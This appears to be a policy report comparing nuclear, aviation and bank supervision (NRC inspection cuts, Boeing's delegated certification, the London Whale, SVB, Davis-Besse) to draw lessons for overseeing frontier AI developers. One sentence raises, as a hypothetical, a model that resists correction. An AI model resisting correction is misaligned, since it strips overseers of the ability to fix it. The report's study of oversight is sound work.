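The case for fewer inspections begins with the safety record since 2000. The yearly number of events that could have led to a serious accident has fallen by about 60 percent. Sudden reactor shutdowns since 2020 have been about half as frequent as in the system's first five years, despite a slight rise in 2023 and 2024. Since 2015, the average yearly number of findings worse than Green has been about 70 percent lower than before. In *Commissioner Weaver's Comments on SECY-26-0014*, Douglas Weaver argued that inspection hours had stayed about the same while plants became safer, partly because plants added backup equipment after the 2011 Fukushima disaster.

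The precursor and shutdown figures are the strongest part of this case, since they depend less on inspectors' judgment. The drop in serious findings is less convincing, because King acknowledges that changes to the security thresholds account for some of it. Inspection hours also varied more than Weaver suggested. Crowell noted that they rose to nearly 2,400 a year between 2007 and 2012 and then fell. The largest improvements therefore followed the years of heaviest inspection, which may have contributed to them. The staff said they could not calculate from these trends how many inspection hours the NRC needs.

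Supporters expect the new screening test to make inspectors more consistent and reduce the time they spend debating trivial problems. Commissioner David Wright said in *Commissioner Wright's Comments on SECY-26-0014* that telling companies about minor problems without formally documenting them encourages voluntary compliance, and that other federal agencies work similarly. The staff had looked at five of these agencies, including the FAA.

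The main objection is that many useful findings concern harm that has not happened yet. Marzano pointed out that most engineering findings are Green because inspectors look for equipment that is close to failing rather than equipment that has failed. Recent inspections had found poor maintenance, inadequate testing and weak management of ageing parts. If the test is actual impact, some of these problems will no longer appear as findings. King's paper concedes that the lighter programme may miss some hidden faults and detect early signs of decline later.

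The changes also interact. With fewer recorded findings, a site will be less likely to reach the 20 or 12 needed to identify a safety culture theme. More problems will appear only in the company's own corrective-action records, while outside teams will check those records less often. An official who reviewed the proposal for one of the NRC's regional offices refused to concur with it. Crowell, citing a dissenting staff view, warned that the original plan could let problems become more significant before anyone noted and addressed them.

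The dispute over the problem-solving team was largely about what an inspection should produce. Over ten years, inspectors had recorded 972 findings under the problem-solving inspection procedure. Twelve were White, and the visiting team had found none of them, so the staff proposed giving the team's work to the residents. Crowell replied that the team was there to judge whether the company's whole system for fixing problems worked, which a count of White findings does not measure. Wright, who supported most of the cuts, wanted to keep the team because outsiders bring a fresh perspective. An outside view matters more now that residents can stay longer at one plant.

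All five commissioners approved the package, but they disagreed about how often to conduct engineering inspections. Crowell and Marzano wanted yearly inspections to continue at least until the NRC had studied the results, and Weaver wanted to wait two years before moving to a three-year cycle. Crowell also cited the conclusion of the Three Mile Island investigators that the NRC had been so preoccupied with licensing new plants that it neglected those already running.

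The NRC will review the new engineering inspections 24 months after they begin. Each site gets one every three years, so about a third of sites may not have had theirs by then. Marzano had asked for a further assessment of the wider changes, to be done in December 2029 after a full cycle, but the decision memo does not set that date. The memo does allow the staff to restore inspections if they see "a significant decline in safety performance". Crowell wanted the staff to specify by the end of 2026 what evidence would show that the cuts had done harm, but the memo does not require this.

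## What the rules let aircraft makers' own employees certify

NRC inspectors check the work of a plant owner's staff, but in aviation an engineer employed by the manufacturer can find, on the government's behalf, that part of an aircraft meets the safety rules.

Aircraft makers' employees can do some of the FAA's work at each stage of approving an airliner. A type certificate confirms that the design meets the requirements, and a production certificate allows a factory to build aircraft to that design. Each finished aircraft then needs an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it is safe to operate.

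### Why the FAA delegates

Someone has to check a new airliner against every applicable requirement, from wing strength to aisle lighting. The work continues after the design is approved, because each aircraft needs its own airworthiness certificate. Boeing was building about 42 of its 737 MAX aircraft a month in November 2026, according to Focal News' *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit* (2026). At that rate, this model alone needs about 500 certificates a year.

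The checks also require specialists in subjects such as lightning protection and metal fatigue. Manufacturers already employ such people to design aircraft. The FAA would have to compete for them and might have too little work for some of them between major projects.

The FAA also argues that delegation lets it use its staff better. When the FAA returned some authority to Boeing in September 2025, it said the change would let inspectors spend more time watching production (FAA, 2025). This is reasonable, because a badly fitted part is easier to see before someone installs a panel over it. But delegation saves time only if the company's employees do the work properly, since the FAA would otherwise have to repeat it.

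The FAA's power to delegate certification work comes from a provision in the U.S. Code's *Issuance of certificates* that dates from the Federal Aviation Act of 1958. The head of the FAA may delegate the examination, testing and inspection needed for a certificate, and the issuing of the certificate, to "a qualified private person" or an employee whom that person supervises. The FAA can withdraw a delegation at any time and for any reason, and it can reopen any decision a designee has made. Anyone affected by a decision can ask the FAA to reconsider it.

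The FAA therefore gives up very little formal authority, but it can overrule a bad decision only if someone at the agency learns that the decision was bad.

### From individual engineers to company units

The FAA can designate individuals as well as organisations. *Representatives of the Administrator*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, lists several kinds of individual designee, including doctors who examine pilots, engineers who check designs and inspectors who check manufactured parts. Many of the engineers have worked for the manufacturers whose designs they checked, so the conflict of interest existed before the ODA programme. But the FAA selected these people itself and dealt with them directly.

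Some organisations also had delegated powers before ODA. FAA's *Establishment of Organization Designation Authorization Procedures* (2004) proposed to give them more functions, standardise those functions for efficiency, and admit types of organisation that the existing rules excluded. FAA's *Establishment of Organization Designation Authorization Program* (2005) adopted the programme in October 2005, and companies could apply from November 2006. Boeing received its ODA in 2009.

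*Organization Designation Authorization*, in the government's online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), sets out the current rule. An applicant needs enough staff, facilities and experience, and the FAA must see a need for the delegation. The company writes a procedures manual, which the FAA must approve. The company's authorized unit may perform only the functions listed in the manual, which must also explain how the company will appoint the unit's members.

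The company therefore chose the people, using a method the FAA had approved. The nuclear equivalent would be the NRC letting each plant owner hire its own resident inspectors under an approved recruitment policy.

This spared the FAA from processing every appointment and let it hold a whole company responsible instead of one engineer. An ODA holder must audit its own unit, watch for problems in aircraft already in service, and notify the FAA of any defect that might make an aircraft unsafe. But the FAA now supervised a system more than the individuals in it, and its staff had less reason to know the people making findings on its behalf. The company both appointed the unit's members and paid their salaries.

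### How a new seat gets approved

Suppose a manufacturer with an ODA wants to install a new passenger seat in one of its airliners. It first writes a certification plan that lists the requirements that apply to the seat and how the company will show that the seat meets each one. Federal rules require, for example, a crash test in which the seat, with a dummy in it, undergoes a deceleration of at least 16 times the force of gravity. The plan also proposes which findings the company's ODA unit will make.

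The FAA then decides which work to keep for itself. It has the most reason to keep work that is new, complex or critical to safety, while a familiar kind of seat test is a natural task to delegate. For the 737 MAX-7, a smaller version of the MAX, which the FAA approved in August 2026, the agency performed or directly reviewed significant work on the flight controls, the system safety assessments and the way the aircraft alerts its crew (FAA, 2026).

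The FAA relies heavily on what the company has told it when making this choice. If the company's plan describes an important new feature as a small change to an old one, the FAA may delegate a finding it would have wanted to make itself.

Company engineers prepare the crash test. Before they run it, someone from the unit checks that the test seat matches the drawings, because results from a specially strengthened seat would not apply to the ones passengers will use. A unit member reviews the test plan, may watch the test, and compares the results with the requirement, including the limit on injury to the dummy's head. If the seat fails, the designers have to change it and test it again.

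If it passes, the unit member signs a finding of compliance. But no unit member can issue the final approval until the FAA has made any findings it reserved for itself. The company must keep the data behind the decision for as long as it holds its ODA.

The FAA may inspect the company's premises and records at any time. Under the U.S. Code, it must also audit each unit at least once every seven years. Banks, by comparison, undergo a full examination every 12 to 18 months. The federal rule requires companies to keep records of their own audits for only five years, so a company could lawfully discard some of them before the FAA's next required audit.

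The crash test leaves a unit member little room for judgement because the requirement specifies the force. A system safety assessment leaves much more, since an engineer may have to estimate how often a sensor will fail and how quickly a pilot will notice the failure. Two honest engineers could reach different answers. Pressure from a manager can matter most in these assessments, because a lenient answer may look as reasonable as a strict one.

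Many of the important questions about a frontier AI model are more like the safety assessment. There is no agreed test for whether a model would resist correction or help someone build a weapon, so a developer's employees who held delegated authority would often have to choose the standard as well as apply it.

### Working for the FAA on a company salary

The company that pays unit members also controls their promotion and job security. If a member refuses to sign, the company may have to deliver an aircraft late, and airlines usually pay much of the price on delivery. Colleagues will know who is responsible for the delay. A member can therefore feel pressure to sign even if nobody makes a threat.

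Employees also have advantages as overseers. They know the history of a design and which colleague to ask about it, and they can object to a drawing before anyone has built the part. An FAA engineer who sees the same design months later may find a problem only when it has become expensive to fix.

The 2005 rule tries to protect unit members by requiring the company to give them enough authority to do their work and to prevent conflicting duties and other interference from affecting their findings. Members may also hold ordinary jobs in the company, provided that the two roles do not conflict. The weakness is that the company has to enforce these protections against its own managers, who may benefit from ignoring them.

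Boeing paid a $3.1 million fine in 2026 for a series of safety violations, according to Reuters' *Boeing paid US$3.1 million fine to FAA over widespread safety violations* (2026). When the FAA proposed the fine in September 2025, it alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed a unit member to sign off a 737 MAX that the member had already found non-compliant, so that the company could meet its delivery schedule. Boeing's unit evidently had the expertise to find the problem, but its member still faced pressure from a colleague to approve the aircraft.

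The FAA has also been slow to deal with such complaints. The Transportation Department's internal watchdog found that changes to the FAA's review process had delayed its decisions on cases of pressure that Boeing itself had reported (DOT OIG 2024). FAA managers had begun a request to expand the functions of Boeing's ODA without knowing that investigations were under way.

### What Congress changed in 2020

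In October 2018 Congress pushed the FAA to delegate more. A new law required it to delegate fully every function in a company's approved manual unless an inspection or investigation, made after the delegation, showed that safety required a limit. The first of the two 737 MAX crashes happened later that month. In December 2020 Congress repealed the requirement in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which also changed several other parts of the system:

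| Subject | Before the Act | Under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| How much to delegate | Full delegation was the default | The FAA has no duty to delegate fully |
| Choosing unit members | Companies appointed them under procedures the FAA had approved | The FAA must approve each new member at companies that design aircraft or their parts |
| Contact with the FAA | The delegation law did not require individual advisers | FAA specialists advise and monitor unit members at makers of large airliners and their engines |
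| Interference | The company had to prevent it | It is also unlawful for individual supervisors at makers of transport aircraft, who can face a civil penalty |
| Critical design features | The delegation law set no special limit | The FAA must first check the assumptions about how people will behave |

The FAA's approval of unit members restores part of the control it had over individual designees. The agency has 30 days to accept or reject each candidate and may not delegate that decision to a company. It must set minimum qualifications that consider technical skill, knowledge of the rules, "good moral character" and any recent record of serious enforcement action. Congress also ordered a review of existing unit members at makers of large airliners, according to the U.S. Code.

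The FAA can let a candidate start work during those 30 days if the company has suitable safeguards. If the FAA then rejects the candidate, it must review every decision that person made. This is a sensible precaution, but the company still nominates every candidate. Although the FAA can reject an unqualified engineer, it cannot choose a stubborn one whom the company did not nominate. It also cannot learn much from an application about how someone will behave when a delivery is late.

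The advisers might do more to help unit members from day to day. They must keep in regular contact with the members assigned to them, explain FAA policy and monitor their work. Neither the company nor the FAA may stop unit members and agency staff from talking to each other. A unit member with doubts about a finding can therefore consult someone outside the company before signing it.

The ban on interference is narrower than its title suggests. The U.S. Code's *Interference with the duties of organization designation authorization unit members* covers "blatant or egregious statements or behavior", such as harassment or threats, that a reasonable person would see as an attempt to influence a finding improperly. It also covers work that conflicts with a unit member's duties. A supervisor who shouts at a unit member may well break this law, but one who mentions the delivery date every morning,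 or later gives the member a disappointing appraisal, probably does not.

The limit on critical design features applies where a failure could have catastrophic or hazardous results. Before delegating a finding of compliance on such a feature, or the review of a safety assessment for it, the FAA must validate the assumptions about human factors, meaning how people notice, understand and respond to what the aircraft does. The FAA may skip this validation if it decides the task is routine.

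The Act therefore governs when the FAA can delegate this work, but does not permanently reserve it for the government. The provision also covers only one kind of assumption. If a company underestimated how often a sensor would fail, this provision would not require the FAA to correct the estimate before delegating.

Congress kept delegation in place. The FAA's ODA Office is still responsible, where appropriate, for having companies draw up plans to regain functions they have lost, and it must lift a limit as soon as it finds that their performance meets its objectives. The Act also set up an expert panel, including FAA and NASA staff and union and industry representatives, to examine whether companies such as Boeing had a safety culture that justified their powers.

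### Boeing's authority in 2026

The FAA has restricted Boeing's ODA but never withdrawn all of it. It stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019, after the crashes, and for the 787 in 2022, because of production quality problems. In May 2025, the FAA renewed the ODA for three years.

On September 29, 2025, Boeing resumed issuing certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, alternating weeks with the FAA. Since July 20, 2026, it has been able to issue them for all aircraft of both models, as FAA (2026) announced. This authority covers the last check on a finished aircraft but does not allow Boeing to approve a new airliner design by itself.

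Alternating weeks with Boeing's unit gave the FAA better evidence than a promise of improvement. The aircraft came from the same production system over the same period, so if Boeing's unit had been more lenient, it should have recorded fewer problems in its weeks. The FAA reported that the findings were comparable over eight months, but its announcement gave no figures.

Boeing's employees knew, however, that the FAA was comparing their work with its own and that the company's authority depended on the result. The comparison is good evidence that they can match government inspectors, but weaker evidence that they will keep doing so now that the FAA has stopped taking its turn. The FAA could test this by occasionally taking back the final check for a week without warning.

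The change comes as Boeing tries to build aircraft faster. After a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight in January 2024, the FAA limited production to 38 a month. It had raised the limit to 47 by the summer of 2026 (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*). Boeing has struggled to reach that rate and says it will not rush. If production does rise to 47 a month, Boeing's unit members will have more aircraft to certify and more deliveries that a refusal could delay.

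The FAA plans to continue its inspections and audits, and its inspectors remain in Boeing's factories. In November 2026 the Transportation Department's inspector general opened an audit of how well the FAA oversees aircraft makers and their suppliers. Focal News noted that the office had last audited supplier oversight in 2008. The office's 2024 report found that FAA inspectors did not ensure that suppliers carried out the checks meant to confirm they could make parts to the approved design.

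## How bank examiners work and what reviews of bank failures found

Thomas Curry, then head of the OCC, told the House Financial Services Committee (2012) that large banks carry out millions of transactions a day and that examiners do not review every one. Because examiners cannot check everything, they mainly judge whether a bank's managers have sound controls for the risks they take. By contrast, a resident inspector can check whether a valve is open, and a unit member can compare a seat with a crash requirement.

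### Access, teams and ratings

Federal law lets OCC examiners look into all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath, even if they don't suspect wrongdoing. When they find a problem, they can issue a "matter requiring attention" (MRA), a written demand that the bank's board and managers correct it. Examiners were already writing these in 1951, before Congress gave regulators full enforcement powers, according to the OCC and FDIC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* (2026). The FDIC (Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation) insures deposits and supervises many state-chartered banks.

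The OCC keeps a team on site all year at the largest banks. JPMorgan Chase had about 65 examiners in 2012. Those who specialised in trading regularly read the bank's own risk reports, and four to six times a year they examined one trading desk or area in depth. They tested its data and valuations, and met its traders, risk managers and auditors. *OCC Needs to Strengthen Supervision of Trading Activities* (2014), an audit by the Treasury Department's Office of Inspector General, found that examiners relied on their own judgement in this work and had no comprehensive set of procedures. NRC inspectors, by contrast, have a written procedure for most of what they do.

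Examiners also use a system called CAMELS to rate each bank from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) on capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity (how easily it can raise cash) and sensitivity to market risk. They then give the bank an overall rating, which is not an average of the six. Regulators generally respond more severely as ratings worsen, as GAO explains, but the link between rating and response is looser than in the NRC's Action Matrix.

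Anyone can look up a nuclear plant's column in that matrix, whereas CAMELS ratings and MRAs are confidential because regulators fear that news of a bad rating could start a run on the bank. The secrecy extends to audits of the regulators. The published Treasury audit has whole pages blacked out where it describes what examiners knew.

The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, also assigns staff to monitor particular large banks continuously. But its supervisors mostly work from their own offices and go to the bank for meetings and closer reviews. They can also order a bank to pay for a report by an outside expert.

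According to American Banker's *Examiners in residence should be pulled out of megabanks*, a panel of international regulators urged the OCC in 2013 to have examiners assigned to different large banks share an office, especially those who had spent more than five years at one bank. They would be less likely to grow close to one bank's managers and better able to notice a problem that several banks shared. Jonathan Fiechter, who led the panel, acknowledged that some large banks are far from any others, so examiners would have to fly in regularly. The OCC's later plan to withdraw its teams also failed on practical grounds. Still, most of what an examiner reads is electronic, so a desk inside the bank matters less to an examiner than an office at a reactor does to a resident inspector.

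Judging managers lets a small team cover a large company, including new products that no rule mentions yet. It also gives supervisors a lot of power that outsiders cannot easily check. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* accepts that supervisors often use this discretion well, but argues that governments should grant it only where no other kind of regulation would work.

### The London Whale

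JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office invested the bank's spare cash and managed some of its risks. Its London traders held a large portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts that work like insurance against borrowers failing to pay. Other traders gave the nickname "the London Whale" to the man behind the biggest positions.

OCC examiners reviewed the office in July 2010, found that it lacked adequate risk management policies, and issued an MRA. The bank's response was unsatisfactory, but the OCC neither challenged it nor checked whether the office had complied. Examiners also had concerns about the office's internal auditors, but did not issue an MRA about them and planned to look again in 2012.

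In November 2011 the portfolio made an unusually large profit, and examiners did not ask why. It began losing money in January 2012. The traders tried to recover the losses by doubling their positions twice, and the bank lost about $6 billion. Reports available to the examiners had shown the risk growing, and managers had repeatedly approved breaches of the office's risk limits.

The Treasury OIG concluded that the OCC had "many opportunities" to act and that a faster, stronger response might have limited the losses. The OCC's own unpublished review reached similar conclusions and also found that managers at the investment office had not been forthcoming about their strategy.

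The examiners were poorly placed to discover this for themselves. The on-site team worked in the United States, and the OCC's five examiners in London helped with individual examinations there but did not monitor any bank continuously. At the end of each month, the bank also moved the positions to a subsidiary that the Federal Reserve regulated, and OCC examiners did not know whether the Fed reviewed those transfers. An AI developer that trains a model in one country and tests it in another could create a similar gap in oversight.

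The OCC later fined JPMorgan $300 million. It also told examiners who review trading to set a deadline for every MRA and check progress each quarter. Those steps might have kept the 2010 demand from being forgotten.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) took deposits from technology start-ups and put much of the money into long-term bonds. When interest rates rose in 2022, the bonds lost value. Most of the deposits were too large for federal insurance to cover in full, so customers had good reason to leave at the first sign of trouble. In March 2023 they tried to withdraw $42 billion in one day, according to *A Mea Culpa From the Fed* (2023), a paper from the American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank. California's regulator closed the bank on March 10.

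The Federal Reserve was SVB's main federal supervisor. GAO calculated that the bank's assets grew by 198 percent between 2019 and 2021, against a median of 33 percent at 19 similar banks. The Fed inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) found that the Fed's supervisory approach had not kept up with the bank's changing risks.

In 2021, supervisors issued six findings about SVB's ability to raise cash in an emergency, according to San Jose Inside's *Federal Reserve's Repeated Warnings Were Not Enough to Save Silicon Valley Bank*. In August 2022 they rated its governance and controls deficient and began preparing an enforcement action, which they had not completed when the bank failed nearly seven months later. Examiners had noted weaknesses related to interest-rate risk in earlier years, but supervisors did not issue their first formal finding on it until November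 2022.

The Federal Reserve counted 31 open findings at SVB at the end of 2022, about three times the average for a bank of its size. Several of the last findings concerned cybersecurity, software development and outside suppliers, according to a list compiled by Reuters. These may have been real weaknesses, but they did not cause the bank to fail. With so many findings open at once, SVB's managers could be busy answering supervisors without dealing with the most dangerous problem.

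The *Key Takeaways* from the Federal Reserve's April 2023 review of Silicon Valley Bank put the bank's board and managers first among the causes of its failure. The review also found that supervisors did not fully appreciate how vulnerable the bank was and, where they did see problems, did not make it fix them quickly enough.

The review's most disputed conclusion concerned the Fed's own policy. After a 2018 law eased requirements for many large banks, the Fed applied lighter rules to banks like SVB. Although no written policy required it, supervisors told the reviewers that they had also felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more proof before acting, according to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary*.

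The American Action Forum agreed that supervision had been weak, but denied that looser rules had caused the failure. The Fed partly conceded this point, saying that stricter requirements might not have saved the bank (quoted in RegReport's *Bank's board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB*, 2023). The staff interviews are better evidence for the change in culture because they come from the people who had to decide whether to act, although those people also had a reason to blame their own delays on pressure from above. If the staff were right, leaders can weaken an embedded team without changing its legal powers.

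### Why examiners acted late

In both cases examiners identified weak controls well before the losses. According to bankregblog's *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, the Fed's inspector general had already reviewed earlier bank failures in 2011 and found that examiners often identified the main risks but did not act on them in time.

But recognising weak controls is easier than judging how much damage they could allow. The OCC admitted that it had not understood the size of JPMorgan's risk, and the Fed said much the same about SVB. An examiner who knows only that a bank's risk policies are poor has a weak argument for interrupting a profitable business. According to the Federal Reserve, an outside review for the New York Fed after the 2008 financial crisis had already warned that examiners deferred to banks in profitable periods and had shifted towards reviewing risk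 processes instead of the risk itself. AI evaluators who read a developer's safety procedures but never test its models could make the same mistake.

Unclear procedures add to the delay. GAO found that the Fed's rules for moving from a finding to an enforcement action were often vague. The NRC's matrix is much clearer about what should follow, but the agency still took nearly 15 months to decide the colour rating for the Arkansas accident, a period in which a frontier AI developer could train and release a new model.

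Defenders of bank supervision reply that the public mostly hears about its failures. If examiners persuade a bank to sell risky bonds in time, no failure follows and the records stay confidential. A witness told the House Oversight Committee (2023) that supervisors cannot be expected to prevent every failure, and that good supervision limits their number. The Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023) supports the point about confidentiality, since it says the Fed released normally confidential records because SVB's collapse was exceptional.

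This is a good reason not to estimate examiners' success rate from two disasters, and researchers have instead used statistics on many banks. It does not excuse the delays at JPMorgan and SVB. Secrecy also conceals cases in which examiners gave in to a bank that then avoided trouble by luck. The main reason for keeping bank ratings secret would not apply to an AI developer, which has no depositors who might start a run. The developer would still need to protect model weights and security details.

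### What changed in 2025 and 2026

US regulators have since reduced or proposed to reduce several parts of this system:

| Subject | Before | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision staff at the Federal Reserve Board | About 500 | October 2025 plan to cut to about 350 by the end of 2026 |
| CAMELS ratings | Management gets special weight in the overall rating | May 2026 proposal to end this and set a threshold of material financial risk for management ratings |
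| OCC threshold for an MRA | Poor practice that "may adversely affect" earnings, capital, risk profile or reputation (2014 definition) | Imprudent practice that has done material financial harm or could reasonably be expected to, or a substantive violation of banking law |

Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, planned to make the staff cuts through departures, retirements and voluntary buyouts, according to Reuters' *Fed's Bowman plans to cut bank supervision unit by about 30%*. Bowman wanted a more efficient division, but former regulators said in Central Banking's *Bowman's Fed may limp on by after staff cuts* that the cuts could make it less efficient. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee in 2025, said the cuts and other deregulation would make big bank failures more likely. The plan covers the Board's division, while the regional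 Reserve Banks do much of the daily supervision.

The ratings proposal came from the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), through which the bank regulators coordinate. FFIEC (2026) argued that ratings should depend on what materially affects a bank's finances. According to Morgan Lewis' *Banking agencies propose major changes to how financial institutions are rated* (2026), one critic replied that financial damage appears late, so examiners could no longer use their judgement about coming problems. Others suggested publishing overall ratings after 90 or 180 days, which would let outsiders check examiners' track record without revealing a bank's current condition. The proposal was still pending in late August.

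The OCC and FDIC have adopted the new threshold for MRAs, which took effect on November 2, 2026, according to Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026). The Fed did not join them but has issued guidance with comparable standards, as the law firm Crowell & Moring explains in *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"* (2026).

Examiners can still mention a lesser weakness as a "supervisory observation", but the bank does not have to act on it. Examiners are not allowed to track whether it does, and they cannot turn the observation into an MRA just because the bank has repeatedly ignored it. NRC inspectors face a similar limit on tracking minor problems.

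The two agencies want examiners and banks to spend less time on paperwork and more on risks that could cause a bank to fail. The OCC expects to issue fewer MRAs and estimates that this will probably save banks more than $100 million a year. The long list of findings at SVB somewhat supports the agencies' argument.

Opponents of the rule said that poor policies and procedures can be an early sign of financial trouble. The agencies answered that this did not match their experience. They also said the new standard would have allowed an MRA about SVB's interest-rate exposure in 2022, because a large rise in rates was reasonably foreseeable. That may be true, but SVB's supervisors already had the power to issue findings. They were slow to use it and to take stronger action, partly because they thought they needed more proof. A higher threshold could make supervisors hesitate more.

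The 2010 demand at JPMorgan is a harder case under the new rule, because it concerned missing policies and the bank stayed profitable in 2012 despite the $6 billion loss. An examiner would have to explain how missing policies could reasonably be expected to cause material harm. But the rule sets a lower threshold for large, complex banks and lets examiners look at a single business line, so the demand might still qualify.

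The agencies refused to define "material" with a number because they want examiners to judge each case on its facts. They also decided not to require examiners to support findings with figures, saying that doing so would give "a false sense of precision". An AI regulator would have no equivalent of core damage frequency to start from, so it too would have to defend its judgement to a company that disagreed.

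The OCC and FDIC concede that the narrower standard could delay the discovery of some risks and, in extreme cases, contribute to a bank's failure, though they think this unlikely. One commenter asked them to seek public comment on the results after about three years, but they said they could not commit to that.

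## The corroded reactor head at Davis-Besse

Examiners at JPMorgan and Silicon Valley Bank noticed weak controls but were too slow to press for repairs. At Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant on Lake Erie in Ohio, the NRC failed in two ways. From 1998 its inspectors saw signs of a leak without recognising what they meant. Then, in late 2001, its headquarters staff recognised a danger and drafted an order to shut the plant down, but let it run about seven weeks past their deadline. The first failure may call for better training or more time for inspectors, while the second calls for a clearer rule about when the agency should step in.

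The plant's owner, FirstEnergy, discovered the damage in March 2002. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) called it the most serious safety issue at an American commercial nuclear plant since Three Mile Island.

### How acid ate through the steel

Davis-Besse heats water in a steel vessel at roughly 150 times atmospheric pressure. The water contains boric acid because boron absorbs neutrons, which helps operators control the nuclear reaction. An 80-ton steel cap, the reactor head, closes the top of the vessel. Sixty-nine narrow tubes called nozzles pass through the head and house the control rods. The nozzles are made of a nickel alloy that resists rust but can slowly crack under stress in hot water.

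When water escapes through such a crack, most of it flashes into steam and leaves white crystals of boric acid. Dry crystals do little harm, and both the NRC and the industry expected the hot reactor head to keep them dry. But some water can stay liquid under the crystals, and the acid in it becomes more concentrated as the water evaporates. Few people at the NRC knew that tests had shown such a solution could corrode up to four inches of steel a year, a rate given in the NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* (September 2002).

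At Davis-Besse, a long crack in Nozzle 3 leaked an estimated 0.025 gallons of reactor coolant a minute. The NRC allowed up to 40 times as much leakage from unidentified sources. Over at least four years, boric acid from the coolant ate a hole the size of a pineapple through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick remained. The lining was designed to prevent corrosion, not to hold back the reactor's pressure. It held, but it bulged slightly and began to crack.

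Workers found the hole by accident when Nozzle 3 tipped to one side while they were repairing it. The six inches of steel around the nozzle should have made that impossible. If the lining had burst, cooling water would have poured out of the reactor. If the emergency systems had then failed to replace it, the core would probably have melted.

### What the inspectors could see

The signs built up over more than three years:

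| When | What was visible | What the NRC did |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Boric acid had eaten away three nuts on a valve, one of them completely | Cited the company in August 1999, but never checked that it had carried out all the changes it promised |
| Late 1998 to May 2001 | Boric acid fouled the building's air coolers so often that workers cleaned them 28 times | Checked the cleaning crews' radiation protection, but not why the coolers kept clogging |
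| From May 1999 | Reddish-brown dust clogged the filters of radiation monitors, sometimes within a day or two; a laboratory found rust in it | Discussed leakage in five resident inspection reports in a row, then recorded no further checks on the search for its source |
| April 2000 | A condition report (the plant's own record of a problem) described red-brown deposits on the reactor head, with photographs | The senior resident knew of deposits but neither inspected them nor told a supervisor |
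| February 2001 | A one-line summary of that report appeared on a list of plant problems | A visiting team chose other problems to examine |

White boric acid crystals suggest a leak, while red or brown ones suggest that steel is corroding too. FirstEnergy taught its staff this after the 1998 valve problem and included it in a test, but some of the people who later dealt with the reactor head missed the training or did not absorb it. The reactor head had already been corroding for years by May 2001, when one of the plant's engineers ended a talk about the valve at an industry workshop with the words "May your boric acid always be white!"

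The NRC inspectors the task force interviewed had no training in this kind of corrosion. The senior resident remembered a modest amount of white crystals, although the condition report described about 15 gallons of red-brown deposits. A FirstEnergy official told GAO about showing the photographs to one of the two residents. That inspector did not remember seeing them but had no reason to doubt the official, and said the images would not have seemed significant at the time. Both residents said they would have expected the company to clean the head before restarting the reactor.

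Workers had cleaned only part of the reactor head when managers, trying to keep to the restart schedule, had the washing equipment removed after a day. The company newsletter then announced that workers had cleaned the head successfully, and the plant's quality auditors praised the work without looking at the head or the video of it. Resident inspectors are there to check this kind of paperwork against the equipment, but nobody from the NRC did.

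FirstEnergy also had plausible explanations for the leakage. In late 1998 a leaking relief valve helped push unexplained leakage up to 0.8 gallons a minute and hid the much smaller leak from the nozzle. After the company fixed the valve in 1999, leakage fell to between 0.15 and 0.25 gallons a minute, still at least twice its earlier level of about 0.06. FirstEnergy then blamed joints above the reactor head, although its own inspection that year had found no leaks there. Nobody worked out that the nozzles were leaking, although the NRC task force concluded that the residents had most or all of the information they needed to do so.

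Staff shortages made the inspectors' work harder. Davis-Besse had only one resident inspector from November 1998 to October 1999, who also had to investigate the corroded valve alone. The NRC spent 1,422 hours inspecting the plant in 1999, while single-reactor sites in the same region averaged 2,558. Regional managers considered Davis-Besse a good performer and sent staff instead to three plants in long shutdowns. But both resident posts were filled again by the time of the April 2000 photographs, so the vacancies cannot explain the most obvious missed warning.

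Only some managers heard about the leaks. The residents' supervisor noted the clogged coolers and filters in a daily log for about three years and often raised them at regional staff meetings, but most of the senior managers did not remember hearing about them. Another manager, whose staff oversaw inspection of the reactor head in 2000, told the NRC's inspector general the same thing and said that specialists might have gone to look if anyone had asked. The inspector general later investigated the April 2000 outage separately. Bell (2004), in *Agency Response to the Office of Inspector General (OIG) Event Inquiry*, summarised the agency's reply using the phrase "institutional failure", which fits the evidence better than blaming one inspector.

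### The shutdown order that the NRC never issued

In 2001 NRC headquarters was worried about a different danger, that the pressure inside a reactor vessel could shoot out a severed nozzle and leave a hole. That spring, inspections at the Oconee plant in South Carolina had found cracks running around nozzles instead of along them, and a crack like this can cut through a nozzle. In August the NRC asked the owners of the most vulnerable reactors to inspect their nozzles by December 31 or explain why it was safe to wait. The inspection required a shutdown, and FirstEnergy wanted to wait until March 31, 2002, when it planned to refuel.

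The NRC had good reason to refuse. All six other reactors from the same manufacturer had cracked and leaking nozzles, and Davis-Besse's operating rules allowed no leak through the walls of the reactor's cooling system. The agency had no guidance for deciding when to shut a plant, so its staff borrowed five safety principles from the guidance for changing a licence. In September they judged that the plant met only one. They drafted a shutdown order and sent it to the commissioners on November 21.

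At the end of the month, the NRC told FirstEnergy about the order and asked what it could offer instead. The next day, the company offered to shut down by February 16, run the reactor seven degrees Fahrenheit cooler, and assign an operator to start emergency cooling if a nozzle failed. The NRC accepted within days. One of its officials later described the measures to GAO as "window dressing". The staff did think the dedicated operator would help, but learned after approving the deal that this person would also have other duties.

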